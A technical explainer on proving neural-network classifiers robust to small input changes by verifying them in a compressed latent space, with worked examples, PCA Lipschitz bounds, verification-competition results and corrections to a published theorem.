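# Certifying a neural network's robustness through a low-dimensional latent space

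## Robustness certificates and the cost of high-dimensional inputs

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that changing an input by less than a stated amount cannot alter a neural network's answer. Engineers want such proofs because an attacker can often flip a trained network's predicted class with a change too small for a person to notice. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) traces the discovery of this weakness to two independent groups, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy. Szegedy's group called such an altered input an "adversarial example", a term that is still used. Proving that none exists tends to require more computation as inputs grow, and a single photograph can hold 150,000 numbers. One response is to compress the input and do the proof on the compressed version.

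A classifier takes a list of n numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) and returns one of finitely many classes. Suppose a network f gives the input x its correct class. In the definition that Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, use, an adversarial example for x is an input y within distance ε of x for which f(y) differs from f(x). The verification problem is to prove or refute the statement that there are none:

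for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ ε, f(y) = f(x).

A certificate at an input x is a radius ε within which the network provably keeps the same classification. It applies only to x and doesn't show that the classification is correct, a limit that Brau and colleagues state explicitly. If a network misreads a stop sign, a certificate shows that it also misreads every copy of that sign altered by no more than ε.

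The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one number. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. If three pixels change by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, the change has ℓ∞ size 0.04 and ℓ2 size 0.05. The two sizes can differ far more when there are more pixels, so a radius means very little without its norm. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives a change of ℓ∞ size 0.01 but ℓ2 size 0.01 × √784 = 0.28.

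For a linear classifier, the certificate can be calculated directly. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of 3x₁ + 4x₂. At the input (1, 1), the score is 7. A change of ℓ2 size r moves the score by at most 5r, because the weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so no change smaller than 7/5 = 1.4 can flip the answer. A change of ℓ∞ size r moves the score by at most (3 + 4)r = 7r, which gives a radius of 7/7 = 1. Neural networks have no such formula, so the tools below are used instead.

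Counting certificates over a test set gives a robustness figure for the whole network. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier also proves robust at a stated radius. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report of an annual contest between verification tools, gives both figures for six networks trained for provable robustness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one network reached 83.54% clean accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, which lets each colour value move by two of its 255 steps. A network of the same design trained for radius 8/255 reached 57.19% and 35.49%. These certified figures are lower bounds. On the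 2/255 network, the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 6.58% of the images, some of which may well be robust.

### How verifiers work

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a network that an attacker can fool within the stated radius, and complete if it certifies every case that is robust. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Certifying a network because many attempted perturbations failed to fool it is unsound, however many were tried. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, can issue verdicts in roughly this way, and its developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound". Even a method that is sound in theory can have bugs in its code, so the contest includes problems with hidden counterexamples, and the organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one.

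One family of verifiers works by over-approximation, which is sound and comparatively fast but incomplete. Most networks alternate linear maps with a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The verifier takes the whole neighbourhood of x and computes, at each layer, a region certain to contain every value the layer can produce. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final region, the network is robust at x. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the scores that break this condition may be ones the network cannot produce. For example, if two neurons always carry the same number, between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but bounds that treat the neurons separately give −0.2 to 0.2. Better tools track such dependencies, though they still over-approximate at each ReLU.

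Branch-and-bound search removes slack by splitting the problem in two wherever the bounds are inconclusive. The verifier then bounds each half, and repeats this until it has proved every piece or found a real counterexample. It can split the input region. For example, cutting the range 0.9 to 1.1 at 1.0 shrinks the false result above to −0.1 to 0.1. It can also split on a ReLU neuron, with one branch for negative inputs to that neuron and one for positive inputs, so that the neuron is exactly linear in each branch. A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so the search must end, which makes it complete. However, it may take a very long time, since m undecided neurons can produce up to 2^m branches. Brau and colleagues credit Guy Katz and co-workers with proving that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the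 worst case.

In practice, the families have merged. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses fast over-approximation to compute the bounds in its branch-and-bound search. It also branches on functions other than the ReLU, although in 2023 Nolte and colleagues thought tree search could not handle such functions.

### What input size does to the cost

The effect of input dimension is easiest to see when the verifier splits inputs. Halving each of n coordinates once gives 2^n pieces, which is 32 for five inputs, about a billion for thirty, and about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. PyRAT, which placed third in the 2026 contest, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

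Splitting neurons does not remove the dependence on n. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs. If every input can change by ε, the sum can change by up to ε times the total of the absolute weights. For weights of Euclidean length 1, that total can be as large as √n, which is 28 for MNIST. A larger range for the sum leaves more neurons undecided, and each undecided neuron can double the search.

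Nolte and colleagues go further and claim that the complexity of robustness verification grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. They argue from the volume of the neighbourhood, but this argument is weak because a box with sides shorter than 1 loses volume as dimensions are added. However, the number of distinct linear pieces of the network that the box meets can grow. How fast it grows for a given network and radius is an empirical question, and the contest results are the best current evidence.

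The contest is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 contest had thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on six of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
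|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (encoded sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs (networks with binary weights) | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
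| VGGNet16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

At five or thirty inputs, the tool settled every problem, including those in ACAS Xu, some of which once took days and now have a time limit of about two minutes each. Above a few thousand inputs, the results are mixed, and difficulty does not consistently rise with the number of inputs. The largest network in the table has a perfect score, but this needs careful interpretation because its 18 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528, and the benchmark's description gives no radius. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet scores tend to understate the tool's ability, because the proposers removed the images that a simple bound could verify and allowed only 100 seconds for each remaining one.

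Direct verification can handle some image-sized inputs, chiefly at small radii and on networks trained to make verification easy. For the six specially trained networks mentioned earlier, 2,994 of 60,000 verification queries were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

### Randomized smoothing

Another way round the cost is to leave the inside of the network alone. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a new one from it. The smoothed classifier returns whichever class f most often gives to copies of x with random Gaussian noise, of standard deviation σ, in every coordinate. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the winning class and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change of ℓ2 size below

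R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.282 + 1.645), or about 0.73.

The reasoning is simplest with two classes. Moving x by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all classifiers that give the winning class probability pA at x, this probability falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, where it drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). The winning class keeps its majority until r reaches σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is what the formula gives when pB = 1 − pA. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

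The formula does not include the input dimension, and f can be any size. But nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to bound its probability. They accept a 0.1% chance that the certified radius is wrong. Even if f assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original f may have an adversarial example well inside R.

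### Compressing the input first

An encoder e maps a full-size input to a shorter list of numbers, which is a point in the latent space. A decoder d maps a latent point back to a full-size input. For certification, the encoder's most important property is how much it can magnify a small change. A Lipschitz constant of e is a number L such that ‖e(x) − e(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. The value of L depends on the norms used. For example, an encoder that adds two pixels has L = 2 with the ℓ∞ norm on the input, since both pixels can change by ε at once, and L = √2 with the ℓ2 norm.

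The simplest widely used encoder is principal component analysis, or PCA. In a dataset shifted to have average zero, the first principal component p₁ is the vector of length 1 along which the data vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Keeping the first k components gives an encoder that computes k inner products, rᵢ = ⟨pᵢ, x⟩, each the sum of the products of matching entries in pᵢ and x. The decoder returns r₁p₁ + … + rₖpₖ. For example, with the single direction p₁ = (0.6, 0.8), the encoder maps the input (2, 1) to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the decoder returns (1.2, 1.6). The difference, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to p₁ and is lost. No other choice of k orthogonal directions gives a smaller total squared error on the dataset. Nolte and colleagues show examples of MNIST digits that stay close to the originals when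 rebuilt from 16 numbers instead of 784.

The method puts the encoder permanently in front of a classifier, forming a composite network h(x) = g(e(x)), where the latent network g takes only k numbers as input. A verifier examines g around the latent point e(x) and proves that its output class stays the same for every latent change up to some size δ, the latent radius. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, a change of size ε to the input moves the latent point by at most Lε. The output class of h therefore stays the same for every input change up to ε = δ/L, but this guarantee is only useful if h is the network actually in use. The verifier handles perhaps 16 inputs instead of 784, but the classifier ignores any information the encoder discards.

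## Which network a latent-space proof covers

A verifier that works in the latent space proves something about the latent network g on a set of latent points. A simple fact about functions turns this into a statement about the composite network h(x) = g(e(x)). For a set S of inputs, write e(S) for its image, the set of all latent points e(y) with y in S. Then:

h gives one class everywhere on S exactly when g gives one class everywhere on e(S).

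To prove this, first suppose that g is constant on e(S). For any two inputs y and y′ in S, the points e(y) and e(y′) lie in e(S), so h(y) = g(e(y)) = g(e(y′)) = h(y′). Conversely, suppose that h is constant on S. Any two points of e(S) are e(y) and e(y′) for some y and y′ in S, so g(e(y)) = h(y) = h(y′) = g(e(y′)). The encoder need not be linear, continuous or invertible, but the deployed system must run the same encoder as the proof assumes.

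For a robustness certificate, S is the set of all inputs within ε of x. Its image e(S) often has an awkward shape, so the verifier checks g on a simpler latent set T, such as a box. If T contains all of e(S) and g is constant on T, then h is robust at x, even if T is much larger than e(S). A loose fit can only make the verifier incomplete, because g may change class at a point of T that no input in S maps to, and the verifier then fails to certify h even if h is robust at x. But if T misses part of e(S), an adversarial example may map to the missing part, and the certificate may be false.

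### Where the latent set comes from

The same reasoning works at any layer of an ordinary network, because the layers before it act as an encoder for the layers after it. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, use this to avoid repeating work. They verify the later layers once on a latent set, which they call a template. For each new input region, their program computes bounds up to the template's layer and stops there if the result fits inside the template. They prove that this is sound, however the template was chosen, if the template passes verification and the bounds on the earlier layers are sound.

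Fischer and colleagues tested how often one proof covers another on a five-layer MNIST classifier. They compared changing every pixel of a digit by up to 0.1 with changing a 2 × 2 patch of the same digit arbitrarily. Although neither set of altered images contains the other, the bounds for the patch changes lay inside the bounds for the whole-image changes in 61.4% of cases at the first layer and 82.7% at the fifth. The researchers note that part of this rise probably comes from the bounds getting looser with depth.

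A larger template T covers more inputs but is harder to verify. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. If the input to a ReLU neuron can have either sign on some set, the same is true on every set that contains it, and a verifier that over-approximates loses precision at each such neuron. A template that covers many varied regions can therefore become too imprecise to verify. Their tool uses templates only where it predicts they will help. On average, it ran only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

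Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint from camera images. They verified only the layers near the output. This is sound if the latent set T contains every value that the earlier layers can produce, but such a set may be too coarse to prove anything. They instead built T from the neuron values that occurred on the training images. A new image can produce values outside T, where the proof does not apply, so the car needs a monitor that warns when this happens. With this method, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight. The successful proof also depends on a second trained network that decides which images show a right-hand bend.

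A verified latent set also covers every other input that the encoder maps into it, including inputs that should get a different answer. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study this problem in text classifiers, where the encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers. One of their classifiers has to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a human. A language model asked to rephrase such a question produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the encoder maps that sentence into the verified set, the proof guarantees that the classifier will give it the same answer as everything else in the set, and that answer is wrong for this sentence.

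Casadio and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which a verified set contains the latent points of few or no real sentences. The proof is then correct but has little practical use. Smaller sets are easier to verify, but fewer unseen sentences fall inside them. The researchers therefore generate rewordings of known sentences and count how many land in each verified set. This estimates the set's coverage but can't guarantee that the next rewording will land there.

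### Four ways to combine an encoder with a verifier

Nolte and colleagues describe four ways to use PCA to verify an MNIST classifier f. Their verifier rewrites a ReLU network as a decision tree, with a linear inequality at each branch and a linear function at each leaf, but the logic of all four methods is the same for any sound verifier.

| Arrangement | What the verifier examines | What runs in use | What follows if the class never changes |
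|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verification | f on the whole neighbourhood of x | f | f is robust at x |
| Decoder search | f on the part of the neighbourhood that the decoder can reach | f | Nothing about the rest of the neighbourhood |
| Built-in encoder | f(d(z)) for latent points z near e(x) | h(x) = f(d(e(x))) | h is robust at x |
| Trained latent network | g(z) for latent points z near e(x) | h(x) = g(e(x)) | h is robust at x |

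Direct verification gives the strongest result about f, but Nolte and colleagues could apply it only to quite small MNIST networks.

Decoder search keeps f but searches only changes to x that are combinations of the first k principal components and that move no pixel by more than ε. Any adversarial example it finds is a genuine one for f. But the search covers only part of the neighbourhood, so failing to find an adversarial example doesn't rule one out in the rest. Nolte and colleagues state that this method "can never prove the absence of adversarial examples", whatever latent radius the engineer chooses. A generative model used as the decoder may reach more realistic inputs, but it has the same limitation as long as it misses some of the neighbourhood.

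The description of the searched set as the image of the decoder is accurate only if x is itself a decoder output. Otherwise, the search must start from x rather than from its reconstruction d(e(x)), because an adversarial example close to the reconstruction may be far from x.

With the built-in encoder, every input passes through e and then d before reaching f. The latent network is f(d(z)), which has k inputs. The image principle turns a proof about the latent network into a proof about h.

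The trained latent network, g, learns from encoded images from the start. The PCA decoder and the first layer's weighted sums are both linear, so they combine into a single linear map from k numbers to the first layer of neurons. Nolte and colleagues train this map along with the rest of the network instead of fixing the decoder in advance. With the same layer widths, g can represent every function that f(d(z)) can. In their experiments, g was more accurate when k was small, with roughly a tenth as many neurons as the original network.

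In the last two arrangements, the certificate applies to h, so it does not cover f if f is deployed instead. Brau and colleagues define certification as establishing robustness "by computation on the deployed model". A proof about the latent network meets this definition only when the encoder is part of the deployed model.

### A four-pixel example

Take images with four pixels, each between 0 and 1, and an encoder with the two directions p₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½) and p₂ = (½, ½, −½, −½). Both have length 1 and they are at right angles, as PCA requires. The latent coordinates are

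z₁ = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) and z₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄).

The latent network g outputs "class A" if z₁ + z₂ exceeds 1, and "class B" otherwise. The input x = (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) has latent point (1.0, 0.8), whose coordinates sum to 1.8, so h puts it in class A.

If every pixel can change by up to ε, the average change a to the first two pixels and the average change b to the last two can each be anything from −ε to ε, independently of the other. The latent coordinates change by a + b and a − b, so the image of the neighbourhood is a diamond centred on (1.0, 0.8), with corners 2ε from the centre along each axis. The sum z₁ + z₂ changes by 2a, so it falls by at most 2ε. The class therefore stays the same as long as 1.8 − 2ε exceeds 1, which gives a radius of 0.4. No larger radius is possible, because lowering the first two pixels to 0.5 changes the class.

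A verifier that uses boxes certifies a smaller radius. Each latent coordinate can change by up to 2ε on its own, so the smallest box containing the diamond runs from −2ε to 2ε in both directions and has twice the diamond's area. In the box's lower-left corner, both coordinates fall by 2ε, so their sum falls by 4ε. The condition becomes 1.8 − 4ε > 1, which reduces the radius to 0.2. No permitted input reaches that corner, because the first two pixels would have to fall by an average of 2ε. The certificate is correct but covers only half the true radius. Cheng and colleagues found the same looseness with boxes and sometimes added bounds on the difference between neighbouring neurons. Here, a bound on the sum of the two coordinates would recover the full 0.4.

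A box that is too small causes a worse error. Suppose g instead outputs "class A" when z₂ exceeds 0.3, and someone forgets that the encoder can double a change and checks a latent box that extends only ε in each direction. With ε = 0.3, z₂ stays at or above 0.5, so the check passes. But the input (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4), which differs from x by 0.3 in each pixel, has z₂ = 0.2 and falls in class B. The true radius for this rule is 0.25.

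Go back to the first rule and suppose that it came from an original network f that answers "class A" when

x₁ + x₂ + 10(x₁ − x₂) > 1.

The decoder returns z₁p₁ + z₂p₂, whose first two entries are both ½(z₁ + z₂), so x₁ equals x₂ on every image it produces. The term with the 10 is then zero, and f gives class A exactly when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. Since z₁ + z₂ = x₁ + x₂, h gives class A under the same condition. So f and h agree on every image the decoder can produce, and h is exactly the composite network that the built-in arrangement makes from f.

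However, f is far less robust than h. Its score is 11x₁ − 9x₂, which a change of ε per pixel can lower by 20ε. The score at x is 1.8, so the true radius of f is 0.8/20 = 0.04, a tenth of the radius of h. For example, the altered input (0.85, 0.95, 0.1, 0.1) has a score of 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8, so f puts it in class B, even though the encoder maps it to (1.0, 0.8), the same latent point as x. Decoder search would find no adversarial example for f at any radius below 0.4, because it only tries changes that keep the first two pixels equal.

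### Why trained networks behave like this

Ordinary training can leave something similar to the factor of 10 in a network. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies networks whose training data all lie in a linear subspace, such as the four-pixel images with x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄. Gradient descent changes the weights of a first-layer neuron by adding multiples of training inputs. It can't change the part of the weights at right angles to all of those inputs, so that part keeps its random starting value. This part doesn't affect the network's outputs on the training data, but an attacker can exploit it by moving an input off the subspace.

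Melamed and colleagues measure the effect by how steeply the network's output changes as the input leaves the subspace. With high probability, this slope is at least

√(½ × share of neurons active × share of input directions outside the subspace).

If both shares are one half, the bound is about 0.35 regardless of the number of pixels. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small perturbation at right angles to the data flips the answer, and that the same perturbation works for many inputs. This second theorem needs far more unused directions than neurons; by its formula (with natural logarithms), a network with 784 inputs could have at most three neurons. It also assumes that only the first layer is trained. Real images lie near a subspace, not exactly in one, and for MNIST, 86 components capture 90% of the variance and 153 capture 95%. The theorems are better read as an explanation of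 how such a weakness arises than as a prediction for a particular MNIST classifier. Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights can reduce the problem.

### Is it acceptable to replace the network?

Both the built-in encoder and the trained latent network avoid this weakness by replacing f with h. Nolte and colleagues defend the replacement by arguing that neural networks come from a heuristic training process and "have no intrinsic merit beyond their predictive accuracy". On this view, engineers are free to make any change that keeps the accuracy high enough. They add that a change is often necessary because high-dimensional classifiers are often not robust, in which case no proof of robustness exists. In the four-pixel example, even a perfect verifier could certify f only up to 0.04.

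Taken literally, the premise is too strong, because nobody would need a robustness proof if accuracy were all that mattered. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports an image classifier with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, so high accuracy on clean images does not imply robustness. A more defensible version is that there is no particular reason to keep f if h is as good in every respect that matters to its users and also comes with a proof.

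Equal accuracy does not establish that. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on up to 10% of them, if their errors never coincide. Researchers call a collection of models with similar overall performance a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models whose test error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's, and notes that some individuals may receive different predictions from many of them. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, finds that such models can also differ in their explanations, their fairness and their robustness on unfamiliar data. Advice based on one model, such as what an applicant should change to get a different decision, may stop working when another model replaces it.

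The same review also gives some support to Nolte and colleagues. It distinguishes arbitrary choices between equally good models, such as the choice of a random seed, from deliberate choices made for a known benefit, such as preferring a simpler model because people can understand it. Choosing h because a verifier can handle it is a deliberate choice. The defence is fairly convincing for a classifier that nobody uses yet, because the developer can test h before release. It is much weaker when f is already in service, because any audit or safety test of f would have to be repeated on h, and a proof about h would not cover decisions that f has already made. Extending the proof to f would require a separate bound on how far the two networks can differ.

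### Only one distance bound is needed

A bound on how far the encoder can stretch distances is enough to show that T contains e(S). If e has Lipschitz constant L, the latent ball of radius Lε around e(x) contains e(S), so checking g on that ball is sound. In the four-pixel example, L is 2 when input and latent changes are both measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and the ball is the box from earlier.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* uses the same step for an encoder that someone else has already trained.

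The proof in that 2026 paper models each class as a bell-shaped distribution of latent points and calculates how far a latent point can move before its class changes. It then converts this distance into a distance in input space, using a Lipschitz constant that holds near x. It needs no limit on how much the encoder can shrink distances.

Such a limit would be a number c > 0 with ‖e(x) − e(y)‖ ≥ c‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so different inputs would have different latent points. No linear encoder into fewer dimensions can satisfy it, because the encoder must map some direction to zero. In the example, raising one of the first two pixels and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the latent point. A theorem of topology also rules out continuous nonlinear encoders if the bound has to hold on a whole neighbourhood. If soundness depended on this bound, compression could never produce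 a certificate. Nolte and colleagues call their bound for PCA "PCA Preserves Neighborhoods", but it too limits only stretching, so inputs that are far apart can still share a latent point.

When the encoder merges inputs, h assigns them all the same class, which can only help its robustness. In the extreme case, an encoder that sends every input to one point has L = 0, so h is robust at every radius but is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes.

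A lower bound matters for accuracy, especially for inputs that belong to different classes. If two such inputs have latent points a distance r apart, a latent network that classifies both correctly must change its predicted class somewhere between them. Its latent radius at either point is then at most r, and the input radius derived from the Lipschitz constant is at most r/L. If r is zero, h must misclassify one of them. The four-pixel encoder maps both (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), so h assigns both to the same class, while f puts the first in class A and the second in class B. If the true classes depend on which of the first two pixels is brighter, f's accuracy depends on the same term that made it fragile.

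## Converting a latent radius to an input radius with a linear encoder

A linear encoder computes each latent coordinate as a weighted sum of the inputs, so an engineer can calculate exactly how far a small input change can move it. For ℓ∞ certificates with PCA, Nolte and colleagues get the input radius by dividing the latent radius by the largest sum of absolute weights in any one component. As with the first-layer neurons discussed earlier, that sum is at most √n, or 28 for MNIST.

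### The PCA bound, line by line

Let p₁, …, pₖ be the principal components that the encoder keeps, and let (pᵢ)ⱼ be the weight that component i gives to input j. The ℓ1 norm ‖pᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of these n weights. Take two inputs x and y that differ by at most ε in every coordinate. Latent coordinate i then changes by

⟨pᵢ, y⟩ − ⟨pᵢ, x⟩ = ⟨pᵢ, y − x⟩ = Σⱼ (pᵢ)ⱼ (yⱼ − xⱼ), with j running from 1 to n.

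Many implementations subtract the dataset's average from the input first, but the average cancels in this difference. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so the change is no larger than

Σⱼ |(pᵢ)ⱼ| · |yⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε Σⱼ |(pᵢ)ⱼ| = ε‖pᵢ‖₁.

This holds for every latent coordinate, which gives the lemma:

‖e(y) − e(x)‖∞ ≤ ε · maxᵢ ‖pᵢ‖₁.

The encoder therefore has Lipschitz constant L = maxᵢ ‖pᵢ‖₁ when input and latent changes are both measured in the ℓ∞ norm. No smaller constant works, because some input change of size ε moves a latent coordinate by exactly Lε. If i is the coordinate with the largest ‖pᵢ‖₁, this change raises each input by ε where pᵢ has a positive weight and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative.

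Nothing so far depends on the components having length 1 or being at right angles, so the lemma holds for any linear encoder. The length matters for the general bound on ‖pᵢ‖₁. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits an inner product to the product of the two vectors' Euclidean lengths. Applied to the absolute weights of pᵢ and a list of n ones, it gives ‖pᵢ‖₁ ≤ 1 × √n. The two sides are equal only if every weight is 1/√n or −1/√n. At the other extreme, a component that uses a single pixel has ℓ1 norm 1, the smallest possible value for a vector of length 1. A latent ℓ∞ radius δ therefore gives the input radius

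ε = δ / maxᵢ ‖pᵢ‖₁, which lies between δ/√n and δ.

The two components in the earlier four-pixel example have weights of ±½, which is the worst case for four inputs. For the first six principal components of MNIST, Nolte and colleagues calculate a largest ℓ1 norm of about 20. Dividing by 20 instead of the worst-case 28 makes the certified radius 40% larger.

The robustness theorem follows because, for any encoder with Lipschitz constant L, a latent radius δ gives h an input radius of δ/L. Nolte and colleagues state the theorem for a latent network made from a decoder and the original classifier, but the proof doesn't use the decoder, so the theorem also applies to a latent network trained from scratch.

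### Two corrections to the published version

The lemma and the method are correct, but the published text contains two slips that could mislead someone who copies the formulas into code.

In the proof of Lemma 5.2, the sums over input coordinates run from 1 to k, but they should run from 1 to n because the inner product of pᵢ with an input has one term for each pixel. A program that followed the proof literally would be unsound. With six components, it would add up the weights of only the first six pixels, which lie in the top-left corner of the image. That corner is blank in MNIST digits, so those weights are practically zero, and the program would divide by a number close to zero and report an enormous radius.

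The robustness theorem (Theorem 5.4) defines the required latent radius as δ = maxᵢ ‖pᵢ‖₁, with no ε. The correct definition is

δ = ε · maxᵢ ‖pᵢ‖₁ ≤ ε√n.

Without the ε, the theorem requires the same latent radius for every input radius. For ε below 1, this is safe but much stricter than necessary. Certifying an MNIST digit at ε = 0.01 would require a latent radius of 20, although 0.2 is enough. For ε above 1, which is a normal radius when pixel values run from 0 to 255, the printed condition is too weak and the theorem is false. The proof and the worked numbers that follow it use the correct relation. The journal version by Nolte and co-authors has both errors too, under different theorem numbers.

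### Where the factor of √n comes from

In the ℓ2 norm, the same encoder loses nothing. The full set of n principal components forms a set of perpendicular axes, so by Pythagoras the squared length of a change v is the sum of all n squares ⟨pᵢ, v⟩². The encoder keeps k of these terms and drops the rest, so

‖e(y) − e(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖y − x‖₂.

The encoder's Lipschitz constant is 1, so a latent ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is also an input ℓ2 radius of 0.5, for any number of inputs.

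The √n comes from the shape of the ℓ∞ neighbourhood, which is a cube centred on x. The centre of each face is ε away from x, but each corner is ε√n away in Euclidean distance. If a component's weights all have the same absolute value, it points from x towards a corner, and the encoder maps the change from x to that corner to a latent change of the same length, ε√n.

The certified ε covers changing all 784 pixels at once by up to ε each, even in the most harmful pattern, so it is a stronger guarantee than its size next to δ suggests after the division by 28. An ℓ2 radius of the same size would allow only 1/28 as much change per pixel if the change were spread evenly.

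### Fitting the latent set more closely

Using a single divisor assumes that every latent coordinate can move as far as the one that can move farthest. The lemma's proof gives a separate limit for each coordinate, so a verifier can instead check a box that extends ε‖pᵢ‖₁ from e(x) in coordinate i. The box contains every latent point that the permitted inputs can produce, so the check is sound, and the box is never larger than the original cube. For verifiers that accept only one radius for all coordinates, the engineer can divide latent coordinate i by ‖pᵢ‖₁ and multiply the matching weights in the first layer of g by the same number. This leaves the classifier unchanged and makes the encoder's Lipschitz constant 1, so the latent radius equals the input radius.

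The limits on pixel values can shrink the box further. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a black pixel can only get brighter and a white one can only get darker. The change in pixel j therefore lies between max(−ε, −xⱼ) and min(ε, 1 − xⱼ). Adding up each pixel's lowest and highest contributions gives a tighter range for each latent coordinate, usually not centred on e(x). Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, so this can nearly halve the width of the box. The smaller box is sound only if the deployed system can't receive values outside the permitted range.

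Even the best box includes latent points that no permitted input can produce. Each coordinate reaches its limit for a particular pattern of increases and decreases, and different coordinates usually need different patterns. The exact set is a zonotope, which is the shape that a linear map makes from a cube. To build it, let cⱼ be the list ((p₁)ⱼ, …, (pₖ)ⱼ), which records how the latent point moves when input j rises by 1. The zonotope consists of all points

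e(x) + t₁c₁ + … + tₙcₙ, where every tⱼ lies between −ε and ε.

It also has a simple formula for its extent in any direction. For latent weights w₁, …, wₖ, the weighted sum w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ can move by at most

ε‖w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ‖₁,

and some change in the cube achieves this. The reason is the same as in the lemma, because the weighted sum of latent coordinates is itself a weighted sum of the inputs.

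A small example shows what each step gains. Take an encoder on four pixels with p₁ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and p₂ = (0.7, −0.7, 0.1, −0.1). These vectors are orthonormal, and their ℓ1 norms are 2 and 1.6. Suppose that g answers "class A" when z₁ + z₂ exceeds 1, and that x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5), which the encoder maps to (1.4, 0.32). The sum is 1.72, so it can fall by 0.72 before the class changes. For the zonotope, p₁ + p₂ = (1.2, −0.2, 0.6, 0.4), whose ℓ1 norm is 2.4.

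| Latent set | Area | Largest fall in z₁ + z₂ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 2ε in each direction | 16ε² | 4ε | 0.18 |
| Box, 2ε by 1.6ε | 12.8ε² | 3.6ε | 0.20 |
| Zonotope (an octagon) | 8.8ε² | 2.4ε | 0.30 |

The last radius is exact, since the input (0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2) brings the sum down to 1. The separate widths help only a little here because the two ℓ1 norms are similar. Most of the loss comes from treating the coordinates as independent.

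The maximum number of faces on the zonotope grows with both n and k. With two latent coordinates and 784 pixels, it is a polygon with at most 1,568 sides. With six latent coordinates, it can have about five trillion faces, so a verifier that needs the region as a list of inequalities, such as Nolte and colleagues' decision-tree method, can't use it directly.

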